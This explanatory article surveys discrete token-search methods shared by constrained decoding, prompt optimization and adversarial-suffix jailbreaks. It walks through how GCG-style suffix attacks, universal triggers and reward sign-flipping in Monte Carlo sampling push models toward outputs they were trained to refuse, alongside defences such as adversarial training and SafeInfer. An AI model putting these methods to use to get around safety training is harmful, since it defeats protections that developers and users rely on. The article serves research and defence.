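# Shared discrete optimization methods behind steering text generation and jailbreak attacks

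## Choosing tokens to control a language model

Discrete text optimization is the automatic search for text that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. The text may be something the model reads, such as an instruction placed before a question, or something it writes, such as a reply that must be a valid date. Researchers use constrained decoding to find probable output that meets a stated requirement, and prompt optimization to find the input that scores best on a task. Security researchers look for adversarial suffixes, which are one form of jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was safety-trained to refuse, and an adversarial suffix is a string that does this when added to the end of a request.

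Methods for steering text generation and for jailbreaking models all choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, guided by a numerical score, and they share algorithms. If much the same code can tune a helpful prompt and defeat a safeguard, how much does progress in prompt tuning also advance attacks, and does it help defenders as much as attackers?

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) says vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, and that text averages about 1.25 tokens per word. Vocabularies have tended to grow. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 50,272 tokens for the OPT models of 2022, 32,000 for Llama 2 and 201,088 for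 gpt-oss, released in 2025. Google's Gemma 3 has about 262,000, according to *DynaSpec* (2025).

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "milk", and their logits after "I would like a cup of" were 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

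The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, build their search on the negative logarithm of that product:

L(x) = −log p(target | x)

A loss is a number that a search is meant to make small, here by changing the input x. This one, called the token-forcing loss, is low when the model is likely to continue x with the chosen target text. In the toy example, "coffee" has a loss of 1.41. If another wording of the sentence raised the probability of "coffee" to 0.9, the loss would drop to 0.11.

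The number is only a stand-in, because it covers the target tokens and not the rest of the reply. Zou and colleagues chose as their target an opening that accepts the request, in the hope that a model that began that way would go on to comply. Checking whether it did requires a separate judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model.

### Why a gradient does not name the next word

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation, showing how fast the result changes when that number changes very slightly. Developers train neural networks by following gradients downhill, and attacks on image classifiers work the same way, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A word can't be moved slightly from "tea" towards "coffee". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST,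 that text lacks this advantage of images because it is discrete.

A gradient can still be computed. A model's first step is to replace each token with its embedding, a vector it looks up in a table with one row per token. The lookup isn't differentiable, but *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that it gives exactly the same result as multiplying the table by a "one-hot" vector, which has a one in the current token's place and zeros everywhere else. That multiplication is differentiable, so one backward pass through the model gives a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Each number estimates how swapping in that token would change the loss.

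The gradient's estimate of how a token swap will change the loss can be badly wrong. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with "tea" at 0, "coffee" at 1 and "gravel" at 5, and the loss at position x is (x − 1)². At the current token, "tea", the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. A small step downhill leads to 0.1, where there is no token. Using the slope to estimate the effect of whole swaps gives a change of −2 for "coffee" and −10 for "gravel", so "gravel" looks five times as good. But switching to "coffee" lowers the loss to 0, while switching to "gravel" raises it to 16.

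*GlitchMiner* (2024) explains that this happens because the approximation is most accurate near the point where the gradient was measured, and a different token may be far from that point. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which compares optimizers on the harmless task of recovering the prompt behind an image, says the gradient "approximately ranks token swaps". Practical methods therefore use the gradient to choose a shortlist of swaps, then run the model on each one to find its actual loss.

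*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a small test of how much of the difficulty comes from discreteness and how much from the goal itself being hard to reach. The goal was a harmless one, getting a model to answer in German. The experimenters first searched for a suffix of 20 real tokens that would push the model's internal activations towards a chosen pattern. They then replaced the tokens with 20 freely adjustable vectors and ran 150 steps of ordinary gradient descent towards the same pattern. With the free vectors, Gemma-2-2B answered in German on 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 28 of 30, better than with real tokens. The goal was therefore reachable, and the restriction to tokens had limited the search. When the experimenters doubled the strength of the pattern, Qwen3-1.7B fell to 21 of 30, largely because it returned empty replies, so free vectors can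 also push a model too hard. Two small models and 30 prompts are limited evidence, but the advantage of free vectors is what the geometry suggests.

### The general problem and its size

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, an open-source framework that gathers these search algorithms under one interface, write the problem of choosing an input as a single formula:

t* = argmin over t ∈ T of Σᵢ L( M(pᵢ ⊕ t ⊕ sᵢ), yᵢ )

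Here t is the trigger, a token sequence from the allowed set T. M is the model, pᵢ and sᵢ are the text before and after the trigger in the i-th example, and ⊕ means joining text end to end. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from the target yᵢ. The goal is to find the trigger with the smallest total loss over all the examples.

For example, let p₁ be a question about lakes and p₂ a question about bread, leave the suffixes empty, and let each yᵢ be the first few words of an answer in German. The search then looks for one string that makes a German answer likely after either question. With a single example, it may find a string that works only for that question; adding examples pushes it towards a trigger that also works on new questions. The set T usually caps the trigger's length and may rule out some characters. The loss can include a term for the trigger itself, such as a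 penalty for text that does not read fluently. The target can also be a label, when the model is a classifier, or a vector that represents the image, when the task is to recover an image prompt.

The allowed set is enormous. Twenty tokens, roughly sixteen words, from a vocabulary of 50,000 give

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴ sequences. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss the figure is about 10¹⁰⁶. A machine that tested a billion billion sequences a second would need some 10⁷⁶ seconds for the smaller of these, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

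Each of the 20 tokens in a string can be replaced by 49,999 others, so the string has close to a million neighbours that differ from it by one token. Testing each neighbour takes a separate run of the model. With its original settings, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient, the suffix search that Zou and colleagues introduced) tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. That is about a quarter of the number of one-token neighbours of its starting string.

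No practical method can show that a sequence is t*, but users and attackers only need a prompt or suffix that works, and there may be a great many of these among the 10⁹⁴ candidates. The size of the space rules out exhaustive search, but it doesn't measure how safe a model is, unlike the number of possible keys, which is one measure of a cipher's strength.

### Three uses, and where they part

| Use | What the search chooses | What it scores | What it constrains | Access it needs |
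| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained decoding | Tokens the model writes | Probability of the text, together with how well it meets the requirement | The output: format, keywords, tone | Logits at each step; gradients too for some methods |
| Prompt optimization | Tokens in the input, such as an instruction | Performance on a set of example tasks | Length, sometimes readability | Anything from outputs alone to gradients |
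| Adversarial suffix search | Tokens appended to a request | Token-forcing loss, or a judge's score for the reply | Length, permitted characters, sometimes fluency | Gradients, logits, or replies plus a judge |

The lower two rows describe the same problem with different targets, and both fit the formula above directly. Constrained decoding doesn't fit it directly because its search chooses the output.

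Whoever runs the decoder can guarantee the format of a reply by excluding any token that would break that format, though the text may still be poor. Searching for a prompt or suffix offers no such guarantee, because a prompt or suffix only shifts the model's probabilities and does not rule out an unwanted reply.

Checking candidates also takes more computation when searching over inputs than when decoding. One run of the model gives a decoder the logits of all 50,000 candidates for the next position, whereas a search over inputs has to run the model again for every candidate it checks exactly. Whoever operates the model controls decoding, while an outsider normally controls only part of the input. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the same person can control both.

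Controlled text generation and jailbreak attacks have different purposes but can use the same algorithms. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes controlled text generation as finding a sequence y such that cᵢ(y) = 1 for every i, where each cᵢ equals 1 if y meets the i-th requirement and 0 otherwise. The requirements might concern fluency, sentiment or the presence of certain keywords. The paper treats the search for an attack prompt as the same problem with one more requirement, that y succeeds as an attack. Guo, Yu and colleagues therefore added this requirement to an algorithm built for controlled generation and used its output as prompts for another model.

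### Access to the model

A searcher's options depend on how much access they have to the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In work on token search, the terms usually have narrower meanings, with white-box access being the ability to compute gradients inside the model and black-box access the ability to see only its outputs.

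Services that expose only a model's outputs differ in how much access they give. A service may return only the finished reply, or it may also report the tokens' log-probabilities or let the user add a bias to chosen logits. Either feature gives a search much more information.

Ben-Tov and Sharif stress that a method needs the model access required by both its optimizer and its loss. Random search uses no gradients, but if its score is the token-forcing loss, it still requires the probability of each target token, which a service that returns only text does not supply. With such a service, the search has to score finished replies with a judge instead. Given these requirements, 113 combinations of the 15 optimizer configurations, 9 losses and 5 types of model access in their catalogue can run.

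Ben-Tov and Sharif use "black-box" for optimizers that use no gradients, although their comparison gave every optimizer the full output logits. A strong result for a black-box method in that comparison therefore does not mean that someone who can see only a chatbot's text replies could repeat it.

### Attack, testing and dual use

Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get around restrictions on what a model may output. The model's own user submits it. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to override the user's instructions. (Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and also use "prompt injection" for users' attempts to override the application designer's instructions.) They attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same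 channel. Both kinds of attack can use an optimized trigger.

Red-teamers attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses, and they can use exactly the same triggers as malicious attackers. Red-teaming differs from a malicious attack in the permission and in what the tester does with the findings. Token search is therefore a clear case of dual use, a term that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies to research with beneficial applications that others could misuse to cause harm.

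Ben-Tov and Sharif list many uses for token search. The attacks are jailbreaks, the evasion of text classifiers, and "corpus poisoning", which plants passages in a document collection so that a search engine will return them. The other uses are auditing how much training text a model has memorized, detecting hidden backdoors, and training models to be more resistant to triggers. Cardoso and colleagues use token search to look for the prompt that most strongly activates one internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, in order to learn what the feature responds to.

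### The families of algorithms

- Constrained-decoding methods adjust or filter the model's choices as it writes, or revise a whole draft until it meets the requirement.
- Gradient-guided token swapping, the family that includes GCG, shortlists replacements by their slopes, tests them and keeps the best.
- Continuous relaxation replaces the tokens by adjustable vectors during the search and converts these back to tokens later.
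- Gradient-free search proposes changes at random, by recombining earlier candidates or by adding likely next tokens, and keeps those that lower the loss.
- Language models can themselves act as optimizers, proposing a prompt, receiving its score and proposing a better one.
- Investigator models learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write effective inputs directly.

Manual search remains a strong baseline for finding a model's failures, but it is slow and hard to scale. Among the automatic methods, Ben-Tov and Sharif see a tradeoff between flexibility and preparation. An investigator model takes a lot of compute to train, but that training serves every input it later writes. A language model acting as optimizer needs no such training, but it can only suggest text that it would plausibly generate, and its instructions usually suit one task. Direct search over tokens also needs no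 training and works with almost any model and loss, but it must start from scratch on each new problem.

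## Constrained decoding: steering the tokens a model writes

Anyone who runs a language model's decoder can change the next-token probabilities before sampling a token. A hard constraint sets some of these probabilities to zero, while a soft constraint raises or lowers them to favor, for example, a formal tone without ruling out any tokens. Hard constraints are simpler, but they distort what the model writes, and correcting the distortion requires the same methods as soft control.

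### Masking forbidden tokens

Suppose a program needs its reply in JSON, a text format for structured data. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. A schema is more specific, and might require an object with a single field, "x", that holds a whole number. Before each token, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string and gives all the others a probability of zero. It then rescales the rest to add up to one and draws from them:

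q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) / m(prefix) for allowed tokens, and 0 for the others.

The prefix is the text so far, p is the model's own probability, and m(prefix) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. With the schema above, the reply must start with a brace, and after the field's name and colon, the decoder allows digits but not letters.

Checking every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common tools avoid this. Syncode and XGrammar compute much of the mask in advance, while Outlines compiles the grammar into an automaton, a table of states and the permitted moves between them. Masking is now routine in production, including in OpenAI's API, according to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026).

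Dang and colleagues also point out a gap in the guarantee. A model can keep writing opening braces, each of them allowed, until it hits the length limit with none closed. They therefore mask any token that would leave too little space to complete a valid string. With an automaton, this takes little computation. The program works backwards from the states in which a string may end, recording which states can reach one of them in exactly one step, two steps, and so on.

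### Why masking distorts the result

Suppose a model begins its reply with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. Its continuations satisfy the constraint 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Valid replies that begin with A then have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that begin with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. To keep the model's relative probabilities among valid replies, the decoder should choose B first with probability 0.09 / 0.099, or about 0.91.

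Masking can leave B's probability at 0.1, because both openings have some valid completion and the mask removes neither. Nine times out of ten the decoder picks A, and the mask then forces it to follow a path that the model would have taken one time in a hundred. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to this early commitment, since the decoder must keep its prefix even if the most probable continuations are all errors.

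*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a formula for the size of the error. Each masked step divides by m(prefix), so the more the mask removes, the more probability the remaining replies gain. If the constraint in the example takes effect at the second token, masking multiplies the probability of valid A replies by 1/0.01 = 100 and that of valid B replies by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1. The odds of A against B become 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 10, which is 90 times too high.

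Özgü and colleagues use a grammar for five-digit binary strings that allows any string starting with 1 but only 00000 among those starting with 0, for a total of 17 valid strings. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce each valid one with probability 1/17, but masking makes it produce 00000 half the time. In an application, the same effect can produce a database query that parses correctly but retrieves the wrong data.

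Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The program lets the model write freely, throws away invalid replies and keeps the first valid one. On average, this takes about ten attempts in the A and B example (1/0.099), but a million if only one reply in a million is valid.

There is also an exact correction for each token, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states as a theorem:

p(token | prefix, valid) = p(token | prefix) × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix).

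Here h is the probability that the model will produce a valid text if it continues freely from that point. For B this gives 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91, the correct value. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls h the "expected future grammaticality" of a prefix. Computing it exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for any real model and most grammars. The methods below estimate h, or a generalization of it, in different ways.

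### Predicting how a prefix will turn out

One approach is to train a classifier to do the predicting. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule:

P(next token | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix + next token) × P(next token | prefix),

where a is the wanted attribute, such as formality, and ∝ means "proportional to". The language model supplies the second factor. For the first, they take finished texts that they have labelled as having the attribute or not, cut each text off at every possible length, and train a small classifier to predict the final label from the fragment. During decoding, the program multiplies the two factors for the model's 200 likeliest tokens and rescales. A perfect classifier would return 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, and so recover the right answer.

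Their strictest test was to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first line of each. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never managed this unaided, and a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time. With three classifiers, one for each requirement, the success rate was 44%, although an automatic grammaticality score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, which reflects the checker's limits more than the quality of his lines. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have been a reasonable word after the seventh syllable, but the decoder chose "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

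More than half the lines still failed, because the classifiers only estimate whether the finished line will meet the constraints. Yang and Klein note that a rule-based system could have guaranteed metre and rhyme by never choosing a word that broke them. This wouldn't work for attributes such as topic and formality, since no single word determines whether a text is formal.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward. They train a "prefix scorer" to predict V, the average reward of the replies that the model would go on to write from a given prefix. The decoder then draws each token with probability proportional to p × e^(λV), where λ sets the strength of the steering. It can also use the scorer less often, by drawing several blocks of tokens, keeping the one with the highest score and continuing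 from there. In their experiments this matched the reward from choosing the best of K complete replies with K up to ten times smaller. The scorer also worked on a base model for which they had not trained it. (COLD, the algorithm behind COLD-Attack, has similar aims but revises a whole draft at once.)

Averaging the reward loses information. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. V is 1 for both, so controlled decoding treats them alike. But if the goal is to weight each finished text's probability by e^reward, the first token's probability should be weighted by e ≈ 2.72 and the second's by (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19.

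### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, begin by writing down the distribution over finished texts that they want to sample from:

σ(s) = p₀(s) φ(s) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(s) φ(s) over all texts s.

The base model gives text s the probability p₀(s). The potential φ gives each finished text a score of zero or more, and the normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a hard constraint, φ is 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest. Z is then the share of the base model's output that is valid, which is 0.099 in the A and B example. For soft control, φ can be a classifier's probability, or e^(βr) for a reward r and a strength β.

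A twist function ψ scores unfinished texts. The ideal twist is the expected potential when the base model writes the rest:

ψ*(prefix) = Σ p₀(continuation | prefix) × φ(prefix + continuation), over all continuations.

With a hard constraint, this equals h, so ψ* is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. Zhao and colleagues describe both FUDGE and controlled decoding as ways to learn twists.

Sequential Monte Carlo builds K texts side by side, called particles, and repeats three steps for each token:

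1. Sampling: the program extends every particle by one token, drawn from a proposal q. This can be the base model or a steered version of it.
2. Weighting: each particle receives the weight [p₀(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] × [ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix)]. The first ratio corrects for any difference between the proposal and the base model, and the second measures how much the token improved the particle's prospects. At the last token, the true potential φ takes the place of the new twist.
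3. Resampling: the program draws K particles from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts get copied and poor ones disappear.

If we run ten particles in the A and B example, with the base model as the proposal and the ideal twist, typically nine start with A and one with B. Each A particle has weight 0.01/0.099 ≈ 0.10 and the B particle has weight 0.9/0.099 ≈ 9.09, so the B particle has about 91% of the total weight. After resampling, about nine of the ten particles will start with B.

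This depends on at least one particle drawing B. With ten particles, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none does, and resampling can't introduce B afterwards. Using more particles lowers that chance, and so does a better proposal, which the twist can supply. If q is proportional to p₀ × ψ, each particle draws B with probability 0.91. In practice the twist is only an estimate, and a poor one means the method needs more particles, but the samples still approach σ as K grows because the final weights use φ itself.

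Zhao and colleagues tested the method on small models. In one experiment, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Such stories were so rare that rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Drawing whole stories from the base model and weighting them at the end generally produced none. Adding resampling with learned twists gave nearly exact samples when there were enough particles, and a proposal that used the twists needed orders of magnitude fewer particles. With that proposal, resampling made no visible difference.

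They also compared ways of learning twists, and none did best in every test, even at this scale. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Their own "contrastive" training raises the twist on prefixes of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists favour. On a second toxic-story task, the divergence between its proposal and the target was 1.11, against 3.24 for FUDGE's training method and 0.98 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the other direction, the divergence penalizes missing some kinds of target text, and contrastive training did best, with 1.07 against 2.00 for FUDGE's method and 1.32 for PPO. It also did best at writing one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium. At filling in missing text, where exact training samples were available, a method that trains the proposal directly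 did better.

### Grammar-aligned and Monte Carlo decoding since 2025

Learned twists need training for each new task. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user program the potentials. The method applies fast checks, such as a grammar, as a mask in the proposal. It uses slower checks, such as running an unfinished program to see whether it crashes, only to adjust the weights. To correct for the mask's distortion, the sampler multiplies each particle's weight by m(prefix), which takes very little extra computation because the masking step already produces that value.

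With ten particles, they obtained these scores. The molecule scores measure drug-likeness and the others accuracy.

| Task | Base model | With grammar mask | Mask and weight correction | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating a planning goal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Data-science code | 0.21 | not used | not used | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

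Correcting the distortion helped modestly on two tasks and made no significant difference to planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may be less biased on these tasks than in ordinary prose, so the A and B example is closer to a worst case than to a typical coding task. Much of the larger gain came from the checks that take more computation, partly because they gave the decoder extra information. In the data-science task, the decoder could run partial programs on the test case, which the plain model could not.

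Two methods from 2026 look further ahead than a mask but avoid most of the sampling. In one, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of sequences, to imitate the language model. The imitation is crude, but the probabilities of all its valid continuations can be summed exactly. Combining the Markov model with the automaton for the constraint gives an estimate of h for every candidate token. On function calls, sentences with required keywords, and database queries, sequential Monte Carlo approached the target distribution with far fewer particles when its proposal used these estimates instead of a mask.

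Özgü and colleagues estimate h with a model as small as a logistic regression. Their method, SHIM, draws 1,000 unconstrained texts for a grammar and records which are valid. It learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the state of the parser that already computes the mask. This is much like FUDGE, but SHIM keeps the mask, so forbidden tokens remain impossible. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On 12 of 14 grammars for short logical formulas, the logistic regression brought the output closer to the correct distribution than masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, an earlier method that learns from dead ends as it samples. Evidence beyond those formulas is more limited. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking did best on one.

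The main practical difference between these methods is when they do the extra computation. Sequential Monte Carlo does it on every request, while SHIM takes a few minutes per grammar and adds very little afterwards, which suits a service that uses the same schema thousands of times. *GrammarRL* (2026) does it even earlier, training the language model itself with reinforcement learning while the mask is on, so that the model can learn which allowed tokens tend to lead to good complete outputs. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) extends the Monte Carlo approach by applying twisted sequential Monte Carlo to masked diffusion models, which start from a text of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

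### Changing the sign of the reward

Sampling, weighting and resampling work the same way whatever φ measures. The program needs a non-negative number for each text, and it makes texts with high numbers more common. Suppose a model writes favourable reviews 70% of the time and unfavourable ones 30% of the time, and the reward r is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. With φ = e^r, favourable reviews rise to about 95%. Changing φ to e^(−r) and leaving the rest of the code the same raises unfavourable reviews to 76% instead.

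Zhao and colleagues write in their 2024 impact statement that techniques for sampling from a harmless distribution of text could, "with a single sign change", sample from a harmful one. They add that a malicious user would need access to the model's weights, and they expect the benefits of better steering to outweigh the misuse.

The sign change doesn't make the two directions equally easy, though. Z measures how common the wanted text already is, and safety training aims to make harmful text rare. As harmful text becomes rarer, the search needs more particles or a better twist to find it, and there are fewer examples to learn the twist from. How much protection this gives depends on how well the search handles rare events, which twisted sequential Monte Carlo was designed to improve.

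Developers can use the reversed sign too. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. This happens less often as training succeeds. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second model to sample low-reward outputs in proportion to p × e^(−βr), then trains the main model to make those outputs less likely. In a test with two-token outputs, short enough to compute the total probability of bad words exactly, that probability soon levelled off under standard training. RePULSe reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward. It also gave a better balance between average performance and rare bad outputs in models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters.

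Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second model is in some sense trained to be harmful and that a capable version could do damage if it leaked. They argue that this adds little new risk because anyone who can run reinforcement learning can already reverse the reward.

Steering can also make a model safer without retraining it. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) adjusted both the internal activations and the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Across six sets of harmful questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 12–49% to 1–6%. The questions were asked plainly, so these results don't show how the method would hold up against an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat it. Researchers have also used decoding-time steering and output schemas to attack safety training, as reported in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into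 Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026), which proposes a training defence.

Algorithms built for attacks have also been adapted for measurement. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They sampled from inputs that favour the token and used weights to correct for this, as in sequential Monte Carlo. One of their methods finds such inputs by taking a random walk through prompts, with steps adapted from GCG, the suffix search that Zou and colleagues built for jailbreaks. On transformers of one to four layers, this kind of sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's activations, and both beat plain random sampling with the same budget. However, if the search finds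 no input that triggers the output, the estimate will probably be zero even when such inputs exist, which seriously limits its use as a safety measurement.

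## Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

GCG, the suffix search that Wu and Hilton adapted to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs, descends from a 2017 method for fooling a news classifier. Algorithms in this family replace individual tokens and use the model's gradient to decide which replacements to consider. Researchers have adapted them to fool classifiers, expose biases in datasets, extract facts from language models, and audit and jailbreak those models, changing the loss far more than the search.

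### Estimate, shortlist, test

One backward pass gives a slope, g, for every vocabulary token at every position, and the difference between two slopes estimates the effect of a swap:

estimated change in loss = g(new token) − g(current token).

The program shortlists the tokens with the lowest estimated losses, tests them, keeps the text with the lowest real loss, and repeats with a new gradient.

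Suppose the text is "The colour of … … is", with two open positions and a vocabulary of four words: "wet", "clear", "grass" and "sky". The goal is to make the model continue with "blue". The search starts from "wet grass", which gives "blue" a probability of 0.02 and therefore a loss of 3.9. Six single swaps are possible, here with made-up numbers:

| Words after the swap | Estimated change in loss | Real probability of "blue" | Real loss | Real change in loss |
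| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clear grass | −1.2 | 0.03 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| grass grass | +0.4 | 0.01 | 4.6 | +0.7 |
| sky grass | −3.4 | 0.15 | 1.9 | −2.0 |
| wet wet | −0.5 | 0.05 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| wet clear | −0.9 | 0.10 | 2.3 | −1.6 |
| wet sky | −2.6 | 0.40 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

With a shortlist of two words per position, the candidates are "sky grass", "clear grass", "wet sky" and "wet clear". Four runs of the model are enough to find that "wet sky" has the lowest real loss, even though "sky grass" has the best estimate. The next step can then reach "clear sky", which might give "blue" a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.2.

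The shortlist saves only two runs in this example, but with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position cuts the number of swaps to consider from 999,980 to 5,120.

### Fooling classifiers

The first version of the search, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), ranked changes by their estimated effects alone, without the real test, so in the "blue" example it would have chosen "sky grass". It was designed to make a classifier put news stories in the wrong category. The classifier read text character by character, and the search changed single characters to raise the loss on the correct category. To find changes that worked well together, it used a beam search that extended the ten most promising sequences of changes side by side.

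By changing at most 10% of a story's characters, the search made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of stories. The changes hardly affected crowd workers who sorted the stories. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the method for defence, by training the classifier on altered stories. This reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and the error rate on ordinary stories from 8.3% to 7.7%. An earlier defence, adding noise to the embeddings during training, left the attack's success rate at 87%. To limit computation, they generated the altered stories with an attack that applied all its changes after one backward pass. They attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the beam search, which is a stronger attack than the one used in training.

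Readers can still understand a word with a wrong letter, but replacing a whole word often changes what the sentence means. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried the method on a word-level classifier of film reviews, they therefore allowed only replacements likely to preserve the meaning. With this restriction, they could make the classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

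In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added a few tokens to the original text without changing the rest. They also looked for a single trigger that would work on any input, by minimizing the average loss over a dataset. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs to shortlist tokens for each position. A beam search then worked through the positions from left to right, using the real loss on the batch to choose among combinations. The beam search helped little against classifiers but substantially against models that answer questions about a passage.

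Adding three words to positive reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. In another task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow from the first, adding one word to it lowered accuracy from about 90% to below 2%. Each of five words had this effect on all three models tested, including one that was not used to find them.

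The trigger words appeared disproportionately often in the dataset's contradictions. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the gradient search and took words from a ranking of how strongly they were associated with contradictions. These words also cut one model's accuracy to below 4%. The gradient search had exposed a quirk of the dataset that the models had learned.

In the question-answering task, a trigger containing a preset answer made a model return exactly that answer to 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the rate rose to 100%. The model apparently chose its answer largely by type, such as any person for "who". They also found a six-token trigger that made GPT-2 produce offensive text, and it worked on a version about three times as large.

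### Drawing out facts and labels

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of the trigger search to study what BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in blanks, had learned. To test whether a model could recognize sentiment without further training, the researchers gave it a review, some trigger tokens and a blank, then searched for the trigger that made words associated with the correct label most likely to fill the blank. Each step of the search took one trigger position, shortlisted tokens by their estimates and ran the model with each of them.

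With the resulting prompts, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. A version of RoBERTa fine-tuned for the task reached 96.7%, so prompting recovered much of that performance without changing the model. The search over different settings took two days on eight graphics cards. The best trigger for RoBERTa was a string of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to guess, including "atmosphere", "dialogue" and "Clone".

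Shin and colleagues also searched for prompts to draw out facts, such as the instrument a musician plays. BERT's first answer was correct 43.3% of the time with their prompts, 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. They call such scores a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, because a better prompt might exist.

The search could put the answers themselves into the prompt, so Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any answer in the training data from the trigger. They acknowledge that when one label dominated the training examples, the prompts still often just made that label more likely. Another experiment tested whether BERT took its answers from a supplied sentence or from memory. BERT got 91% of answers right when a sentence stating the fact came with the question. When the researchers replaced the facts in those sentences with false ones,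 BERT gave the stated answer only 56% of the time, so much of its earlier success had come from memory.

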